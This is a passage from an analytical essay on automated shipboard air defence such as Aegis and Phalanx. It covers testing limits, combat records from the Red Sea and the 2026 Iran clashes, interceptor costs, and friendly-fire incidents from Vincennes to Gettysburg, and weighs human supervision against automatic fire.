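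Using an uncrewed test ship avoids the risk to sailors from targets that go astray. During one trial, a drone imitating a subsonic anti-ship missile struck the cruiser *Chancellorsville*, and the repairs delayed the next round of testing by about half a year. DOT&E wrote that without Aegis on an uncrewed test ship, it was not possible to assess how well Aegis cruisers and destroyers defend themselves.

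In 2014 the Navy planned to fill the gap with a validated simulation test bed by 2020, although nobody had agreed how to check it against reality for the last few miles around the ship. The simulation now in development for the newest version of Aegis is due in 2028.

Live trials have had mixed results. In October 2023 the destroyer *Carl M. Levin* intercepted ballistic and subsonic cruise-missile targets at the same time. Defense Daily's *Destroyer Successfully Tests First Simultaneous Intercepts Of Ballistic Missiles And Drones* lists two of each. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* describes a less successful test in March 2024, in which a destroyer with the newest version of Aegis used a simulated interceptor against a real ballistic target. Problems with the radar and with Aegis itself prevented the testers from collecting much of the data they wanted.

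In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E said it had too little data to determine how effective either current family of Aegis versions is, or how well they would withstand a cyberattack. It classified its assessment of one recent variant's effectiveness but said publicly that the variant was "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. The fiscal 2025 edition of its *Aegis Modernization Program* also reports that tracking exercises on the cruiser *Chosin* revealed faults in Aegis and in the network ships use to share radar data. Mechanical trouble on the ship then cut the test short.

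Aegis has been tested against some threats mainly in simulation. DOT&E reports only a simulated engagement of a manoeuvring hypersonic missile. DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer* describes using simulation runs to evaluate that class, which does not use Aegis, against anti-ship missiles. The 2014 chapter repeated a request that the Navy improve its Aegis ships' defence against fast surface craft near coasts, and within ten years small fast boats were sinking Russian warships.

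More trials would help, but trials alone could not prove that a ship's defences are highly reliable. A navy would need roughly 600 interceptions in a row without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a ship stops at least 99.5% of missiles. No navy fires that many realistic targets, so published figures for raid survival will always depend on a model.

The US Navy may lose some of its ability to test these systems. In January 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the Navy decide whether to keep the capability its self-defence test ship provides. The Navy agreed only in part.

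### *Stark*, *Hanit* and *Moskva*

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was not at war with the United States and called the attack a mistake. The crew had known about the aircraft well before it fired but did not treat it as an attacker. A lookout saw the first missile only seconds before impact.

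*Stark* had a Phalanx gun, but it was in standby and could not fire. The ship's officers were responsible for that setting. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement had allowed the ship to defend itself, and it blamed the captain and the tactical action officer for failing to use the weapons they had. Automatic mode might still not have saved the ship, because Phalanx sits near the stern on frigates of this class and the superstructure blocks part of its view forward. The crew had not turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

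On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah fired an anti-ship missile from the shore at the Israeli corvette *Hanit*, which was patrolling off Beirut. The missile hit the ship and killed four sailors. *Hanit* carried a Phalanx gun and Barak missiles for defence, but neither was ready to engage. The Israeli navy did not expect Hezbollah to have such a weapon, and many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby, so letting the defences fire automatically seemed more dangerous than the threat of a missile. According to Israeli press accounts of the inquiry, an officer on board had switched off part of the defences without telling the captain. The investigators also criticised how the navy had handled earlier intelligence that Hezbollah might have the missile.

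Much less is known about the Russian cruiser *Moskva*. Ukraine says two of its Neptune missiles hit the ship on 13 April 2022, and US officials supported that account. *Moskva* sank the next day. Russia blamed a fire that set off ammunition. The ship carried long-range and short-range defensive missiles and six AK-630 guns. Russia has published no investigation explaining what state these defences were in or who had decided on that state. A document that supposedly lists faults in the ship's radars and weapons before the war has circulated online, but its authenticity is unconfirmed. The defences may have been off or broken, failed to detect the missiles, or fired and missed.

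Only *Moskva*, then, might be a case of automatic defence failing in use. On *Stark* and *Hanit*, people judged an attack unlikely and left the system unable to fire. They had some reason to, because both ships were operating among friendly or neutral aircraft, where a captain has most to fear from an automatic weapon.

### The Red Sea from 2023

Combat interceptions by ships used to be rare. In one of the few well-documented cases, in February 1991, the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile heading towards the battleship USS *Missouri*. In October 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles, and interceptions became almost routine.

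Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, said that ships fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 long-range interceptors in the first 15 months of fighting in the Red Sea. They also fired 20 other missiles, some of them short-range Evolved Sea Sparrows and the rest SM-3s, which are built to stop ballistic missiles. Their five-inch guns fired 160 shells. According to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, the Navy's ships, aircraft and submarines together engaged more than 400 drones and missiles. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025), an article on Military.com, gives 380 engagements. That figure equals the 220 missiles plus the 160 shells, so it probably counts rounds fired rather than targets engaged.

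McLane said the ships fired about two rounds at each incoming missile. At that rate, the ships' 220 interceptors would account for about 110 targets. Fighters, helicopters, guns and jammers must have dealt with many of the rest.

None of these figures gives a success rate. Engaging a target does not always destroy it, and the Navy has not published its misses. Houthi weapons hit merchant ships, as TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* notes, but none hit an American warship. If all 400 targets had been separate attacks on warships, the absence of hits would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 130 gets through, which is close to the standard a ship needs. But the Houthis aimed many of their weapons at merchant ships, and many were slow drones, so the evidence does not rule out a much higher rate for modern missiles.

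British and French warships also shot down drones. In 2024 the American destroyer *Spruance* shot down a more demanding mix of three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones.

The closest call came on 30 January 2024, when a Houthi cruise missile came within about a nautical mile (1.85 km) of the destroyer *Gravely* before Phalanx destroyed it. At 300 m/s, it was about six seconds from the ship. Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, which carries CNN's report, says destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* calls the interception the first use of Phalanx in the conflict.

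USS Gravely's gun stopped the missile at about the range it was designed for, but it is unclear why the ship's other weapons had not stopped it earlier. An official confirmed the shot but would not say why, according to *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024). The crew may have seen a low-flying missile late, or an earlier shot may have missed.

Public accounts also do not establish whether Phalanx was in automatic mode. The timing does not settle it, because an alert operator in manual mode could have fired it in time against a subsonic missile.

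The same uncertainty applies to nearly every shot in the Red Sea. People may have done much of the work. McLane said that the lessons sent back to ships included which buttons to press in a given scenario, which a crew needs to know only if it is operating the system by hand. Most drones also leave enough time for a person to decide. Neither point shows what happened when a fast missile appeared at short range.

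The Navy got better at learning from each fight. Ships once posted data tapes home and waited months for an analysis. Analysing the first Red Sea engagement took about 40 days, but by early 2025 an analysis took about 48 hours. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that the Navy had used this process 55 times to make quick changes to tactics and software. Engineers ashore and crews who could act on their advice therefore deserve part of the credit for the ships' good record.

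### The 2026 war with Iran

Iran can mount heavier attacks than the Houthis, so the war that began on 28 February 2026 could have been a much harder test. Most of the public evidence comes from the two sides' statements, which contradict each other. A ceasefire on 8 April halted most of the fighting, but clashes continued at sea while the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

On 4 May, two US destroyers entered the Persian Gulf through an Iranian barrage, defence officials told CBS News (*2 U.S. Navy destroyers transit Strait of Hormuz after dodging Iranian onslaught*, 2026). Three days later, Iran attacked the destroyers *Truxtun*, *Rafael Peralta* and *Mason* with missiles, drones and small boats. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the region, said that its forces intercepted the attacks and that no ship was hit (Schuler, *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S.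 Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Iran said that the ships suffered "significant damage" and retreated (Chouiref, *Iran confirms missile, drone attack on US destroyers near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

The later incidents are harder to interpret. In June, Iran said it had fired "warning missiles" at two destroyers. Space War's *Iran says fired 'warning missiles' at US destroyers in Gulf of Oman* quotes CENTCOM denying that this happened. In early September, Iran launched ballistic missiles at an aircraft carrier and a destroyer, and then twice at another warship.

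| Date in 2026 | Reported attack | US account | Iranian account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Missiles, drones and boats against three destroyers | Attacks intercepted, no ship hit | Significant damage, ships retreated |
| 5 June | "Warning missiles" at two destroyers | No attack took place | Both ships left the area |
| Early September | Ballistic missiles at a carrier and other warships | Ships evaded them, nobody hurt | Two destroyers significantly damaged |

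Iran named the two destroyers it claimed to have hit in September as *Delbert D. Black* and *John Paul Jones*. It gave no details of the damage, according to Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026), and CENTCOM denied the claim the next day. The American account is also one side's, but it is more plausible because serious missile damage to a destroyer is hard to hide from the crew's families and from anyone who sees the ship in port.

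Even the American account does not show that interceptors worked every time. CENTCOM's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026) uses the word "evaded" for the September attacks and mentions no interception. A ship can evade a missile by manoeuvring or by deceiving its seeker, and some missiles simply miss.

CENTCOM did not name the weapons that stopped the May attack, as Sky News Arabia's *ما هي المدمرات الأميركية التي استهدفتها إيران في هرمز؟* points out. President Trump wrote that the drones were "incinerated while in the air", but this does not show that a laser hit them.

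The clearest tally for a single ship again comes from *Spruance*. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the ship destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a 12-month deployment, returning to San Diego in November 2026. The article does not identify the weapons used or their operating mode. A person clearly fired in one incident a few weeks before the war, when an American fighter jet shot down an Iranian drone approaching the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*.

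Officials told CBS News that an American ship's five-inch gun missed an approaching Iranian vessel several times in March, although these may have been warning shots. A helicopter then hit the vessel with two missiles, according to *U.S. fired at Iranian vessel that approached aircraft carrier, officials say*.

### Slow drones and sea drones

Engineers designed the older automatic criteria for objects that approach like missiles. A propeller-driven attack drone of the Shahed type flies at about 50 m/s, a sixth of the speed of a subsonic missile. If it flies 5 m above the water, a radar 20 m up could in principle detect it more than nine minutes before impact. But a filter that removes birds and other slow objects may also remove the drone. Lowering the speed threshold catches more drones, but also more helicopters and light aircraft.

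Ukraine's Magura V5 sea drone is about 5.5 m long and sits very low in the water, so a ship's radar might not pick it out from the waves until it is close. It can reach about 42 knots, or 22 m/s. If the crew first notices it at 2 km, they have about 92 seconds to respond at that speed, the same as they would have against a subsonic missile at the radar horizon. If several boats arrived from different directions, the crew would have to divide that time among them.

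Ukraine has used such boats to sink ships built to fight much larger opponents. The boats badly damaged the landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak* in August 2023. Ukraine says they sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets* on the night of 31 January 2024, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* two weeks later and the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* in early March, and video from the boats supports these claims.

These losses are only partly a test of automatic close-in weapons. *Ivanovets* carried two AK-630 guns, but *Tsezar Kunikov* had older 57 mm guns, and *Sergey Kotov* had a 76 mm gun and machine guns but no close-in weapon system. Russia has not explained what the crews saw or which weapons they used. Gunfire can work against these boats. Russia said that *Sergey Kotov* and a sister ship destroyed three of them in August 2023, seven months before others sank *Sergey Kotov*. But a ship's defences have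 to work in every attack, and Ukraine could study its own video after each one.

The US Navy had already adapted Phalanx for part of this problem. Newer versions have a thermal camera that an operator can use to aim at boats and slow aircraft. The operator has more work in this mode than against a missile, because a fishing boat and a sea drone can look alike until the last few hundred metres.

### What an interception costs

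An SM-2 costs about $2 million and an SM-6 about $4 million, according to the Military.com article. An SM-3 costs between $9 million and nearly $28 million. A ship that fires two SM-2s at a drone spends about $4 million to stop a target that may have cost $20,000 to $50,000. The SM-2s and SM-6s in McLane's tally together cost about $560 million.

Other totals are higher. In April 2024 Fabey and Roaten (2024) quoted the Navy Secretary, Carlos Del Toro, as saying that the Navy had used nearly $1 billion in munitions and defended against about 130 attacks. That works out to almost $8 million per attack, but the $1 billion may include weapons fired at targets ashore.

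Comparing the interceptor's cost with the drone's exaggerates the waste, because the drone's target is worth far more than either. A new destroyer costs over $2 billion, so a pair of SM-2s is worth its price if it reduces the chance of losing the ship by 0.2 percentage points, even without counting the crew's lives. McLane said that captains are not worried about the cost of a missile, "nor should they be".

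Running out of interceptors is the more serious concern. A destroyer that carried 60 interceptors and fired two at each target would use them all on 30 drones, worth perhaps $1 million together, and would usually have to visit a port to reload. A navy's total stock is limited too. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military policy, estimates that the defence of Red Sea shipping had used 168 SM-2 and 112 SM-6 interceptors by mid-2025. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that doubling or tripling production takes an extremely long time because the parts are so complex.

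Crews have therefore turned to cheaper weapons. The destroyer *O'Kane* used its five-inch gun against drones while protecting a convoy, and a Navy helicopter shot one down. The Navy also loaded more short-range missiles onto its fighters, and US Air Force jets have used laser-guided rockets that cost a few tens of thousands of dollars each. A helicopter or jet pilot is usually close enough to identify the target. Aircraft are well suited to stopping slow drones, but they must be in the right place before the attack.

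Lasers could be much cheaper to fire. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in November 2025 that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 km/h in trials off Scotland. The ministry put the cost at about £10 a shot and said the laser would be on a destroyer by 2027. The US Navy has a laser called HELIOS on the destroyer *Preble*. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, said in early 2026 that HELIOS had stopped four drones in a demonstration at sea. Both announcements came from organisations with an interest in the weapon, and neither included the total number of attempts.

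A laser needs no ammunition, but it has to hold its beam on one spot until the target fails. Suppose that takes five seconds, with two more to switch targets, and that the beam is effective up to 3 km. Against drones flying at 50 m/s, the laser has a minute and can stop about eight. Against missiles flying at 300 m/s, it has ten seconds, enough to stop one. Fog, spray and rain weaken the beam and reduce these numbers. For now, a laser can save a ship's missiles for harder targets but cannot replace them.

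Interceptor drones cost more per shot than a laser but can meet an attacker several kilometres from the ship in bad weather. In 2025 the US Navy began putting two American types, Coyote and Roadrunner, on destroyers. A Coyote costs roughly $100,000, a twentieth of the price of an SM-2. CENTCOM's statements on the May and September attacks do not mention either type, so there is no public evidence yet from the fighting in 2026 of how well they defend a ship.

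## When have they fired on the wrong target, and could the crew have prevented it?

Warships' air defences have fired on an airliner, on friendly aircraft and on ships of their own side. The US Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for firing on something that nobody meant to attack. In most of the known cases at sea, a person gave the order to fire, including in the deadliest, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* killed 290 people.

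### *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, was fighting Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire two missiles at it. The missiles killed everyone on board. Within weeks, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that investigators blamed the crew, not Aegis.

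Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, found that the ship's data tapes often contradicted what the crew remembered. The first mistake came when a crew member queried the aircraft's transponder. His equipment accepted replies only from a chosen distance. He had set this to the airport, and it did not follow the aircraft. He saw a military code, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody followed this up.

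As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer repeatedly called out that it was descending and speeding up, although his own console showed it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects whatever doesn't fit. Captain Rogers's air-defence adviser also had the correct height on his console, but he passed on the false report without looking. Rogers was watching the boats on large displays that could not show height in real time. He had declined to fire at 20 miles, and by the time the aircraft was 10 miles away he had less than a minute to decide.

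His superiors disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that Rogers had to treat an aircraft as a threat if it had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and ignored repeated warnings.

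Both men were judging their own side, and the early American account was incomplete. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that *Vincennes* had been in Iranian territorial waters. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, later wrote that he had tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless.

Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly throughout, so Scharre argues that it would have held fire under a doctrine statement written for sea-skimming missiles. It might have fired under one based on Crowe's reasoning. If that statement had covered any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles, Aegis would have killed the same people sooner. Automating the decision would have avoided the misread display but would not have corrected the belief that an unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas was probably hostile.

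### Two guns that hit friendly ships

In October 1989, the cargo ship *El Paso* and the assault ship *Iwo Jima* were in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia. Rounds from *El Paso*'s Phalanx struck two people on *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer. In the usual account, the gun hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell, with *Iwo Jima* beyond it. There seems to be no public investigation report to confirm this. If the account is right, the gun worked roughly as its designers intended, shooting at an object until it stopped being a threat. Phalanx could not recognise that a friendly ship lay behind the target.

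The frigate *Jarrett* hit the battleship *Missouri* with gunfire on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. *Missouri* had launched chaff, a cloud of metallised strips that confuses a missile's radar. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun, two or three miles away and in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, about four rounds struck *Missouri*. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

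The department places this during a real attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile and says the gun malfunctioned. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, during a false alarm that began when the crew of a British ship saw smoke from an oil well. Neither account explains why Phalanx treated slowly drifting chaff as a threat. In the second account, though, people made the first mistake by raising a false alarm, and the automatic gun then fired.

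The burst was too short for an operator to notice it and stop it in time, but the crew could have prevented it beforehand by setting the gun not to fire towards *Missouri*. A 270 m battleship seen side-on from 4 km fills about four degrees of the horizon, so a ten-degree safety sector would have protected it while blocking only a thirty-sixth of the gun's all-round arc. But someone would have had to keep adjusting the sector as the ships moved. If *Missouri* had crossed *Jarrett*'s view at 5 m/s, it would have reached the edge of the sector in about 43 seconds.

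### A premature order and a misunderstood drill

The Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx guns, one of which hit the jet instead. Both crew members ejected, and *Yūgiri* rescued them. Japanese investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Early reports had raised the possibility of a fault in the gun.

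Whether the officer could have timed the order safely depends on the length of the tow cable. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put it at about 2.5 miles and a Japanese official at 100 m. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or 175 m/s. With the long cable, the target would have passed any given point 23 seconds after the jet, which is enough time for an officer to let the jet go by and then release the gun. With the short cable, the gap was about half a second, too short for anyone to time the order. In either case, the officer chose when to fire, and the jet was closing on the ship in the way Phalanx is designed to identify as a threat.

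In an earlier accident, no automatic system chose the target. Just after midnight on 2 October 1992, the American carrier *Saratoga* fired two Seasparrow missiles at the Turkish ship *Muavenet* during a NATO exercise. The missiles killed five people, including the Turkish captain.

The officers in *Saratoga*'s control room thought they were running a simulated attack, but they had not told this to the sailors they woke to operate the missiles. According to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, the officers then gave permission to "arm and tune", not knowing that the operators had learned to use this phrase only for real launches. An operator at the launcher asked whether this was real. A colleague in the control room, who had not been briefed either, said it was, without checking with the officers beside him.

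*Saratoga* had people in the loop by any formal definition, since officers approved each step and a sailor pressed the button. But the sailor could not find out which ship he was firing at and could speak to only one person in the control room. The court of inquiry described him as little more than a trigger that others directed.

### Friendly aircraft over the Red Sea

The German frigate *Hessen* had been in the Red Sea for only a few days when it fired on an American Reaper drone on 26 February 2024. The crew could see the drone on radar but could not identify it, according to a German navy spokesperson cited in Task & Purpose's *German warship accidentally fires at U.S. drone over Red Sea*. Its transponder was off. The crew asked allied forces whether the drone was theirs, learned nothing useful, and fired two SM-2 missiles. Both missed for technical reasons, a defence ministry spokesman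 told reporters (Bruxelles2, 2024).

Time pressure explains little here, since the crew had time to make enquiries. Another organisation had the information that would have identified the drone. The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* cites the German magazine Der Spiegel as reporting that the Reaper belonged to a separate counter-terrorism operation. *Hessen* shot down two Houthi drones the day after the mistake, so a crew that refused to fire on unidentified drones would not have been safe either.

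Ten months later the American cruiser *Gettysburg* made a worse mistake, although it had more help available. It was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts, which the Houthis had just attacked. On the night of 21–22 December, the cruiser shot down an F/A-18 as it approached the carrier to land. Both crew members ejected in time. Within about a minute, *Gettysburg* fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship also targeted a third but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

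The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles. By then, most of the usual ways to tell them apart had failed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF system, which queries aircraft transponders, worked only intermittently, and the people on watch did not know this. Link 16, the datalink over which aircraft report their identity and position, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

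The hidden IFF fault could mislead the crew about how likely an object that doesn't reply is to be a missile. Suppose one missile and two friendly jets are approaching, and the ship queries one of them at random. If IFF fails to get a reply from a friendly jet only 1% of the time, an object that doesn't reply has a 98% chance of being a missile (1 ÷ 1.02). If IFF fails half the time, the chance is 50%. An officer who doesn't know about the fault will treat an even chance as near certainty, and an automatic rule would make the same mistake.

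Aegis also has its own safeguard. It queries a target before every missile launch and blocks the launch if it receives a valid military reply, according to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. Eyer believes that software faults delayed such replies on *Gettysburg*. He wrote before the Navy published its investigation and relied on unnamed sources, so this detail is less certain than the IFF trouble. If he is right, the automatic block and the crew's judgement both failed because they depended on the same signal.

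Other people nearby had better information. The strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on one of the supposed missiles, and somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. For almost five minutes, the officer overseeing the battle for the strike group still gave no order to hold fire.

Investigators found the *Gettysburg* captain's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent given what he could have known, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames poor cohesion and too little joint training. The ship had sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

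No similar naval case from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Navy took almost a year to publish its *Gettysburg* findings.

| Ship and year | Target | Who made the final decision | Information available | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Iranian airliner, 290 killed | The captain | Correct height on the consoles, civilian transponder code | A glance at the adviser's own console |
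| *El Paso*, 1989 | *Iwo Jima*, one killed | Apparently the gun | The other ship's position | A safety sector, or more distance between the ships |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | *Missouri*, nobody hurt | The gun, in automatic mode | *Missouri*'s position | A safety sector, or a warning before the chaff launch |
| *Saratoga*, 1992 | *Muavenet*, five killed | Officers and sailors who misunderstood each other | The officers knew it was a drill, the operators did not | A briefing, or a truthful answer to the operator's question |
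| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | American A-6, crew survived | The gunnery officer | The pilot could have given the jet's position | Waiting for contact with the jet |
| *Hessen*, 2024 | American drone, missed | The crew | A radar track, but no transponder signal | A shared list of flights, or a working transponder |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Two F/A-18s, one lost | The captain | Others in the group knew the jets were friendly | Telling the watch that IFF had failed, and heeding the radio calls |

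People made the decisions that caused 295 of the 296 deaths in the table, but this does not show that automatic fire is safer. Captains have usually kept a person in charge of long-range missiles and reserved automatic fire for short-range guns, which do less damage when fired at the wrong target. Nobody has published how many hours ships spend in each mode, so the error rates cannot be compared.

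### How much control does a supervisor have?

Critics of automated air defence argue that a person who approves or watches a machine's choices may have little influence over them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it, or to miss something because the computer did not point it out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. People without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events they had to notice, compared with 59% for people whose aid was usually right but failed to flag these events. Both groups' instruments showed everything they needed.

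The best-studied military example is Patriot, the US Army's land-based air defence system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to trust that classification. In the F/A-18 case, Scharre's *Army of None* describes how the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

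John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied these accidents for the US Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that earlier tests had shown Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but crews received little preparation for this. Their training consisted largely of routine drills and encouraged them to trust the software. Hawley also thinks the job suits people badly, because a supervisor watches for hours while nothing happens and must then overrule the machine within seconds. Doing this well takes more expertise than firing by hand, but armies tend to see automation as a way to manage with less.

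In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) extend the argument to air defence in general. They say operators have real control only if they understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation and can question the machine's choice. In their view, decades of automation have eroded all three, until the operator's approval adds little. They also think minimal supervision has come to look like an acceptable international standard because states have used such systems for so long, although no government ever openly argued for it.

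The naval cases support much of this. *Gettysburg*'s watch did not know that IFF was failing, and *Vincennes*'s crew had a false picture of the situation. But *Vincennes*, one of Bode and Watts's main cases, also exposes a weakness in their argument, because the crew believed the petty officer's shouted reports over Aegis's correct data. Bode and Watts could reply that Aegis displayed the data badly, and Crowe asked for better displays. On *Saratoga*, however, operators lost control in the same way with very little automation, because they lacked information and a chance to question the order.

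Bode and Watts, like Hawley, draw their evidence from accidents. It shows that having a person present is not enough to make supervision effective, but it cannot show how often supervision succeeds, because inquiries seldom examine cases in which an operator checked again and held fire.

Scharre is more hopeful about the US Navy. He contrasts the Patriot units of 2003 with Aegis crews, who write and test their own doctrine and, he thinks, feel responsible for every shot. On this view, supervision can work if an organisation puts enough effort into it. The *Gettysburg* case weakens his example, because the ship had Aegis and its crew had been certified for deployment.

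### Repeating an error

Scharre's main worry about autonomous weapons is that they can repeat a mistake until somebody intervenes. A person who fires at the wrong aircraft may notice the parachutes or hear a shout on the radio and stop, but a machine that misclassifies one friendly jet will misclassify the next in the same circumstances, and will keep firing while it has ammunition and targets. He therefore measures the danger of a weapon partly by how much damage it could do before a person regains control.

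The crew of *Gettysburg* repeated the error once, within about a minute, and did not fire at the third jet. An automatic rule working from the same bad data could have launched at all three within seconds. At one launch every ten seconds, it could have fired 30 missiles in the five minutes before anyone gave an order to hold fire, provided enough aircraft met its conditions.

Ships in a fleet can also share a fault. Suppose 30 ships each have a 1% chance of firing on a friendly aircraft during a large raid. If their crews err independently, three or more ships will make the mistake in about one raid in 300. If the same software fault causes every error, all 30 ships will make it in one raid in 100. The average number of mistakes per raid is 0.3 in both cases, but only a shared fault creates a realistic risk of every ship firing on friendly aircraft in the same raid. A US Navy officer told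 The War Zone that the IFF problem on *Gettysburg* turned out to exist "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis.

Crews are not fully independent of one another. They attend the same schools, read the same intelligence warnings and expect the same attacks. After the attack on *Stark*, American captains in the Gulf all received revised rules that stressed their right to shoot first. Still, Rogers and Carlson reached opposite conclusions about the same airliner, whereas two copies of one program with the same data would have produced the same result.

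### The case for automatic fire

Defenders of automation reply that it saves ships and that people make more mistakes when they are rushed. Navies rarely disclose the firing mode, so the harm from leaving automatic fire off is easier to see than the successes of using it. The attacks on *Stark* and *Hanit*, whose guns were not ready, killed 41 sailors, while the table includes one death from a gun that apparently fired by itself. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for automation, because automatic mode might not have saved *Stark* and captains use it sparingly.

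The *Vincennes* case supports the claim about haste. The petty officer became more excited as the aircraft approached, and the medical specialists linked his false reports to stress and fatigue, which do not affect a computer. The adviser said he had to make a split-second recommendation.

A hurried person can also get a very hard decision right. In *Sources of Power*, a book about how experts decide, Klein (1998) explains how the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down the Silkworm heading for *Missouri*. Michael Riley, the officer in charge of *Gloucester*'s air defence, saw a radar contact that looked much like the American A-6s returning along the same route, some with their transponders off. He felt almost at once that it was a missile, though he could not explain why, and gave the order to fire well under a minute later. For some time afterwards, he did not know whether he had killed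 an American crew.

According to Klein, the missile flew lower than the jets, so it emerged from the radar clutter over the coast slightly later, and Riley noticed this without realising it. A programmer could write the same test as a rule, but only after somebody had identified the clue. Riley's success shows that an experienced operator may notice something the designers left out, but it does not make intuition reliable, since the petty officer on *Vincennes* was just as sure but was wrong.

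Time pressure is a good argument for automatic fire against fast missiles, but it does not explain the *Hessen*, *Yūgiri* or *Saratoga* incidents, where people could have waited or asked again. Against aircraft and slow drones, better information and a few more seconds would usually help more than firing faster.

### What the crew contributed

These crews failed most clearly at approving individual shots. In five of the seven cases, somebody approved the wrong one. The record is biased, because it rarely includes occasions when somebody rightly declined to fire. Carlson's judgement of the airliner is one documented example, and *Gettysburg*'s third jet may be another.

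Nobody in the seven cases stopped a shot once it was under way. Stopping a gun burst was hardly possible. A long-range missile allows more time, since one averaging 800 m/s takes about 20 seconds to cover nine nautical miles. That is long enough to press the self-destruct button that Galluch demonstrated to Scharre, but only if someone already suspects a mistake. The pilot whom *Gettysburg* shot down knew that the missile was coming for the jet, but the people who could have destroyed the missile did not. Switching a system off beforehand is easier and would have spared *Missouri*, but *Stark* shows the danger of doing so at the wrong time.

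Crews had more influence over how they set up the weapon. A safety sector, a clear briefing or a rule requiring contact with the tow aircraft would have prevented four of the accidents. Crews could have put these measures in place and checked them hours before any shooting, when they did not need to react quickly.

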